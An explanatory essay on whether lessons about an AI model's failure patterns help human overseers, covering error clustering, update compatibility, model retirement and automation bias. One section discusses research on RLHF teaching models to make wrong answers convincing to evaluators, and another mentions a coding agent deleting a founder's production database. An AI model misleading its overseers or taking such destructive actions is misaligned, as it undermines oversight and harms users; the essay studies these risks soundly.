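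The drop from five patterns to one doesn't prove that the stronger model's errors are more scattered. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems involve fractions. A weak model gets 200 problems wrong, 50 of them fractions. A stronger one makes a fifth as many errors of every kind, so it gets 40 wrong, 10 of them fractions. Fractions account for 25% of both models' errors, but the error ratio falls from 1 to 0.11. The stronger model's errors are just as clustered, yet fractions no longer pass the threshold. The pattern is still useful for deciding what to check, since an overseer who checks only the fractions, a tenth of the answers, will see a quarter of the errors. But nine out of ten of the answers they check will be right, which makes it hard to stay alert.

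*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most recent evidence on whether the errors of today's models still cluster. It uses 136 simple questions that people are surprised to see a strong model fail, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question has four nearly identical versions, and 18 recent models answered every version six times.

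The errors appear to cluster strongly. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, the model overlooked a changed detail in a familiar question, for example by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle. An overseer could learn to watch for all these errors. A language model classified the causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

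This pattern is less useful than it sounds, for two reasons. Questions with images made up 58% of the test, so their 73% share of the wrong answers is only moderately higher than chance would produce. The total also depends heavily on weak models, with the two least reliable producing a third of all the wrong answers. The most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about as dependable on questions about images as on those about reasoning and language, though it made too few errors for a precise comparison.

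GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly. Even if all its errors had been on questions with images, it would still have answered about 96% of those questions correctly, an error ratio of 0.04. No lesson at that level of detail comes near the threshold of 0.5. The model's error rate in ordinary use is probably even lower, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had already failed.

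Narrower patterns could have higher error ratios, but results on the four versions of each question suggest they will be hard to find. If a model failed because it lacked some skill, it should fail on all four versions. But Kelly and colleagues found that failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the 12 most reliable models, 61% to 85% of the questions that caused any failure did so in only one version. An overseer who saw a model miscount one set of mugs would learn little about whether it would miscount the next.

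Different models also tend to fail on the same version of a question, so the failures are not random. For one question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three produced 11 in total. Something about it misleads models in general, but nobody has described it in a way that an overseer could learn. Because models share these failures, a second model may be a poor check on the first.

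Other errors occur on some attempts at a question but not on others. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the models' unreliability to questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half to these inconsistent errors. An overseer can't learn from a lesson which attempt will fail, but asking the model again and comparing its answers would catch some of them.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe a similar change over a longer period in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. Their survey covers tests of whether a model can work out what another person believes. Early models such as GPT-3 mostly failed these tests, which would have been a simple pattern to teach overseers. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, pass many of the standard versions but can fail after a small change in the wording. An overseer can't easily tell in advance which changes will cause a failure.

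Training may still help overseers of current models, because what people find hard is a bad guide to where the models fail. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 kinds of question and found that the kinds people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the tasks people did best on and models did worst on. A short lesson could correct overseers who expect a model to fail on the same questions as a person.

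### Expecting an error without being able to correct it

Overruling the model raises team accuracy only when the overseer is more likely than the model to be right. In a group of questions with error ratio r, the model's accuracy is 1/(1 + r), so the overseer's accuracy on those questions has to be higher than that.

| Error ratio | Model's accuracy in the group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
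| 2 | 33% |

In the 2023 exam-question study, people working alone were right 52.8% of the time. If they did no better than that on GPT-3.5's weak subjects, overruling it would have raised their scores only in groups with an error ratio above about 0.9. When a pattern just passed Stringham and colleagues' threshold, they would have been right to suspect the model but would have scored lower by overruling it. This could explain how lessons might improve failure prediction without improving team accuracy, although no experiment has measured both in the same people.

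Stringham and colleagues leave open what such a person should do. One obvious answer is to look things up. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works when overseers know little about the subject. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each person read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and could search the web for about 20 minutes, but could not consult another AI. Everyone was told that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct.

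Afterwards, people were right on 74% of the questions, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73% on average, and two of them did better than all 106 of the others.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who expected GPT-4 to be right gave too much weight to evidence that supported its answer. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem more reliable. In the second wave of the experiment, a bonus of $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Web searches may also mislead people on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, which could explain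 some of the effect.

An earlier experiment by the same team let 192 people question a language model directly, on four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). Each person had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 got it right. In 40 of those cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the model gave the right answer when questioned. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will work on a more capable model that is consistently wrong.

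Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate than the others when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). This finding was exploratory, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Some earlier results were more hopeful. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model did better on MMLU than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model (p = 0.04, and p = 0.01 in a repeat of the experiment). They suggest that people answered the questions they already knew and left the rest to the model. But harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so we can't tell from these data whether they are right. If they are, the teams did well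 because people knew things the model didn't, not because they could tell when it was wrong, and that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

It has probably shrunk least in perception. The people who tested Kelly and colleagues' questions needed about a minute for a typical one and answered 90.8% of those in the final test correctly. An overseer who has learned to distrust the model on a task like counting mugs can therefore usually find the right answer. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. If the person and the model made their mistakes independently, an overseer who overruled the model at every disagreement would replace four or five correct answers with wrong ones for each error corrected. A second look at the picture would help, because the people's mistakes were mostly slips.

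In law or medicine, an overseer without the relevant knowledge cannot take such a second look, and may do best to hold the answer back or refer it to an expert. If the overseer has to investigate alone, a lesson could change how they investigate. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew only that the model was usually right, so they began each search expecting to confirm its answer. Someone who had learned that the model often gets Lojban vocabulary wrong might look harder for evidence against its answer, or might too readily find fault with correct answers.

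## Do the lessons hold up in working use?

Most experiments on training overseers test people minutes after the lesson, on the same model the lesson described. In a real job, the developer may replace the model, the model may learn from its overseers' decisions, and an overseer may work for days without seeing an error.

### When an update moves the errors

An update that makes a model more accurate can make its overseers' decisions less accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor has no way of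 knowing this, so she accepts the wrong predictions.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what people have learned about the old version:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. She accepts every prediction for the elderly and checks all the others, and her checks are always right.

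| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on 200 elderly patients | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Model's errors on 800 other patients | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Compatibility score | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Team accuracy | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The two updates are equally accurate, but with the incompatible one the doctor misses 20 errors and spends her time checking 800 predictions that no longer contain errors.

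The score barely reflects this damage. Bansal and colleagues write that it falls to 0 if all the errors are new, but that doesn't follow from their formula. All the incompatible update's errors are new, yet it scores 0.98, because two accurate models must agree on most cases. Counting only the patients on whom the doctor trusts the AI is more informative. The old version was right on all 200 of them and the new one is right on 180, which gives 0.90. In a strict form of this idea, Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a person's mental model if it is right wherever the person trusts the AI and the old version was right.

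An experiment in the assembly-line game with the AI called Marvin tested the effect of updates. Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it used to get right. Workers who got the compatible update scored higher than workers whose Marvin never changed. Those who got the incompatible update scored lower, even though Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to learn a new failure pattern.

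The workers recovered with practice, but they found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. The doctor would wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back, so she would probably take much longer to notice that the model was now making errors in different cases.

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing how they train it. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual measure of error, or loss:

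new loss = usual loss + λ × usual loss on the cases that the old version got right

With the penalty weight λ set to 1, a new version's error on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as one on a case both get wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested this penalty on predictions of reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. Without it, compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. These updates were unusually drastic, since the old version had learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000. The penalty raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but reaching high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

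### New errors in language models

Updates to language models also introduce new errors. A negative flip is a right answer that turns wrong after an update. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flip rates that reached more than 60%, with more flips when the new version was only slightly better overall. Flips were especially common in summaries, partly because even a small drop in a summary's score counts as one.

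In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates to small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Average accuracy rose with every update, but each new version failed on some questions that the old one had answered correctly. Asked to pick the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the correct option, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions in five of the updates had each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of these.

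In multiple-choice questions, negative flips tended to occur where the old version had low confidence. The link was weaker in maths and weaker still in programming, so an overseer can't assume that new errors will appear where the old version was unsure.

The new version's confidence is a better guide, but mainly for someone who already knows that the old answer was right. On one multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu ranked the questions that the old version had answered correctly, putting those with the lowest confidence first. A flip ranked above a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time. When they included all the questions, as an overseer at work would have to, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% by chance. No other signal worked best across all tasks and updates.

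People may not notice on their own when an update changes a system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

A short supplementary lesson could cover only the cases in which the right decision has changed. The selection algorithm of Mozannar and colleagues seems well suited to this, because it starts from the overseer's habits and looks for examples that correct them. Here, those habits would be the ones the overseer learned in the course on the old version. The doctor would need one lesson showing that the AI now fails on some elderly patients, and another showing that she can stop checking the rest.

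Bansal and colleagues are cautious about retraining people after each update. Developers may release updates too often for busy experts to keep up, one update can change the model's behaviour in a great many cases, and it may not be possible to summarise the changes in a way a person could follow. They see retraining people and making updates compatible as complementary.

### How long a lesson stays current

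A course on a commercial language model will probably be usable for little more than a year before the model is retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version dated September 2025, as retired on 30 November 2026, 14 months later. Claude Opus 4 lasted 13 months. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after that version's date.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for its generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. In that time, an organisation has to find the replacement's failure patterns, write new lessons and teach them to its overseers.

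Organisations that always want the newest model have to do this much more often. By early December 2026, Anthropic listed five Opus models newer than Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. An organisation that adopted each one would have changed models about every two and a half months. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it misses later improvements.

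Even if the model stays the same, its errors can change because the cases do. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a diagnostic system that reads patients' electronic records. If the hospital changes its record-keeping software, the system may misread the new format. If wealthier people move into the area, the system may have to diagnose patterns of disease that were rare in its training data. Overseers who learned its failure patterns before such a change would be looking for errors in the wrong cases.

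Developers often respond to such changes by updating the system, which can create another problem. If two hospitals separately update their copies of the same product on local data, a doctor who works at both may enter the same symptoms and get different diagnoses. A lesson learned at the first hospital could then mislead the doctor at the second. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour.

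### A model trained on its overseers' approval

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually fit a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people can't see that an answer is wrong, this training does not discourage it.

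The training could then correct the errors that people notice and leave the rest, or it could teach the model to make wrong answers look right. The table shows both possibilities for a model that starts with 100 errors in 1,000 answers. It assumes that overseers catch 90% of visible errors and 20% of convincing ones.

| | Before training | Visible errors corrected | Some errors disguised instead |
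|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Convincing errors | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Errors caught | 62 | 17 | 23 |
| Errors missed | 38 | 33 | 57 |
| Share caught | 62% | 34% | 29% |

In both cases, the overseers catch a much smaller share of the errors. But in the middle column they let fewer errors through, because the model makes half as many. The training leaves the organisation worse off only in the last column. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to mislead people.

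Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that after RLHF, models were barely better at their tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in that experiment. One task was to answer questions about long stories, but the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not reward an argument for being true, only for sounding good.

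Chandna and colleagues reran one of the experiment's three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of it exploiting the reward model. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, it learned little, but the exploitation didn't return. So the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

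They didn't repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers, and they accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. It remains uncertain how strongly ordinary training produces this effect.

Lessons could make a model's errors change faster. Suppose overseers learn that a model invents legal citations, start rejecting those answers, and the developer trains the next version on their decisions. The next version should invent fewer citations, but the lesson will then seldom apply. A larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that no lesson covered, and overseers will fall back on habit when judging them.

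To keep the lessons up to date, the organisation needs a record of errors that doesn't depend on the overseers' judgement. Experts with plenty of time and access to the source documents could check a random sample of the outputs that overseers accepted. Their checks would show which errors overseers still miss despite the current lessons.

### Rare errors

Experimental lessons usually show overseers many model errors, whereas a good model makes few in working use. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs a day from a model that is wrong 1% of the time, and has learned a failure pattern that covers a quarter of its errors. The overseer will see the pattern about once every four working days. A pattern that covers 5% of the errors will appear about once a month.

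Long runs of correct answers can also make people stop checking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people whose job is to check automated recommendations come to accept them without checking them properly. It also cites the argument that the better a system performs, the less prepared a person is to take over from it.

Wang and colleagues then analysed 695 reported incidents with AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. In some incidents involving highly autonomous agents, people had stopped supervising while the agent was still working as expected. These reports can't show how often supervision lapses, because nobody reports lapses that do no harm.

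With agents, an overseer may also have no chance to reject an error. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a business founder's production database, and the founder found out only afterwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on both the model and how an organisation deploys the agent. Overseers of agents would therefore need to learn which actions to block or approve before the agent takes them, and a course written for one deployment may not suit another that uses the same model.

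Experiencing failures during training can make people check more, at least in the short term. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked the program's advice more thoroughly than the others. But the training didn't clearly stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

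Knowing a failure pattern may help most when there isn't time to check everything. In the earlier example of maths problems, those with fractions made up a tenth of the answers but a quarter of the errors, so checking them finds two and a half times as many errors as checking a random tenth. The overseer only has to recognise which outputs fit the pattern, without getting better at judging any single output.

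### General training and training on one model

A general course on AI teaches people that models make mistakes, but not where a particular model makes them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. The doctors then diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given the original advice.

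So 20 hours of general training did not protect the doctors from faulty advice. It may still have reduced the harm, but the trial can't show this because every doctor had taken the course. The trial also didn't test training on a specific model's failures. To compare the two kinds of training directly, researchers could give one group a general course and another a course on the model's own errors, then test both with the same faulty advice. Some of the errors should fall outside the patterns taught to the second group, to show whether it had become careless about other errors.

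Professionals seem to want information about the particular model. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *"Hello AI"*, interviewed 21 pathologists about an AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual diagnoses, the pathologists wanted to know in advance about the AI's strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to be strict or lenient. These interviews are a good guide to what a course should cover, but they don't show whether it would help. People can like a lesson that does little for their accuracy, as happened with the hotel-review tutorials.

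The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limitations. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

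### Remembering the lesson

The hotel-review, question-answering and traffic-light experiments all tested people straight after their lessons, so the results don't show how much an overseer would remember after a week or a month if errors were too rare to give them much practice. In some of them, people could also see their own rules or a set of guidelines during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

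Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes that training programmes measure retention and whether the skill carries over to a new version of the model. In the proposed programme, overseers first practise on a chosen set of the model's failures and on pairs of cases in which a small change reverses its answer. They then get cards that state when to trust the model and when to double-check, and learn when not to use it at all. The organisation adds new failures to the lessons as they come to light at work. Lee did not test the programme in a trial.

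One of Lee's measures, the "reliance slope", is the share of correct answers an overseer accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. An overseer who accepts 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones has a slope of 10 points. If training changes these figures to 90% and 25%, the slope rises to 65 points. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, so an overseer can't improve the score just by becoming more suspicious. An organisation could calculate the slope before a course, after it and again some months later.

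Measuring an overseer's catch rate at work takes time. An overseer who reviews 100 outputs a day from a model with a 1% error rate will see about ten errors in two working weeks. If they catch seven of the ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Someone also has to find out which of the accepted outputs were wrong. Lee suggests checking a sample when the right answers are slow or expensive to obtain.

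Organisations could get results sooner by mixing old cases with known answers, including some the model got wrong, into an overseer's normal work. Telling overseers afterwards how they did on these cases would also refresh the lesson. But the share of errors would need to stay low, or overseers might come to distrust the model too much, as may have happened in He and colleagues' training.
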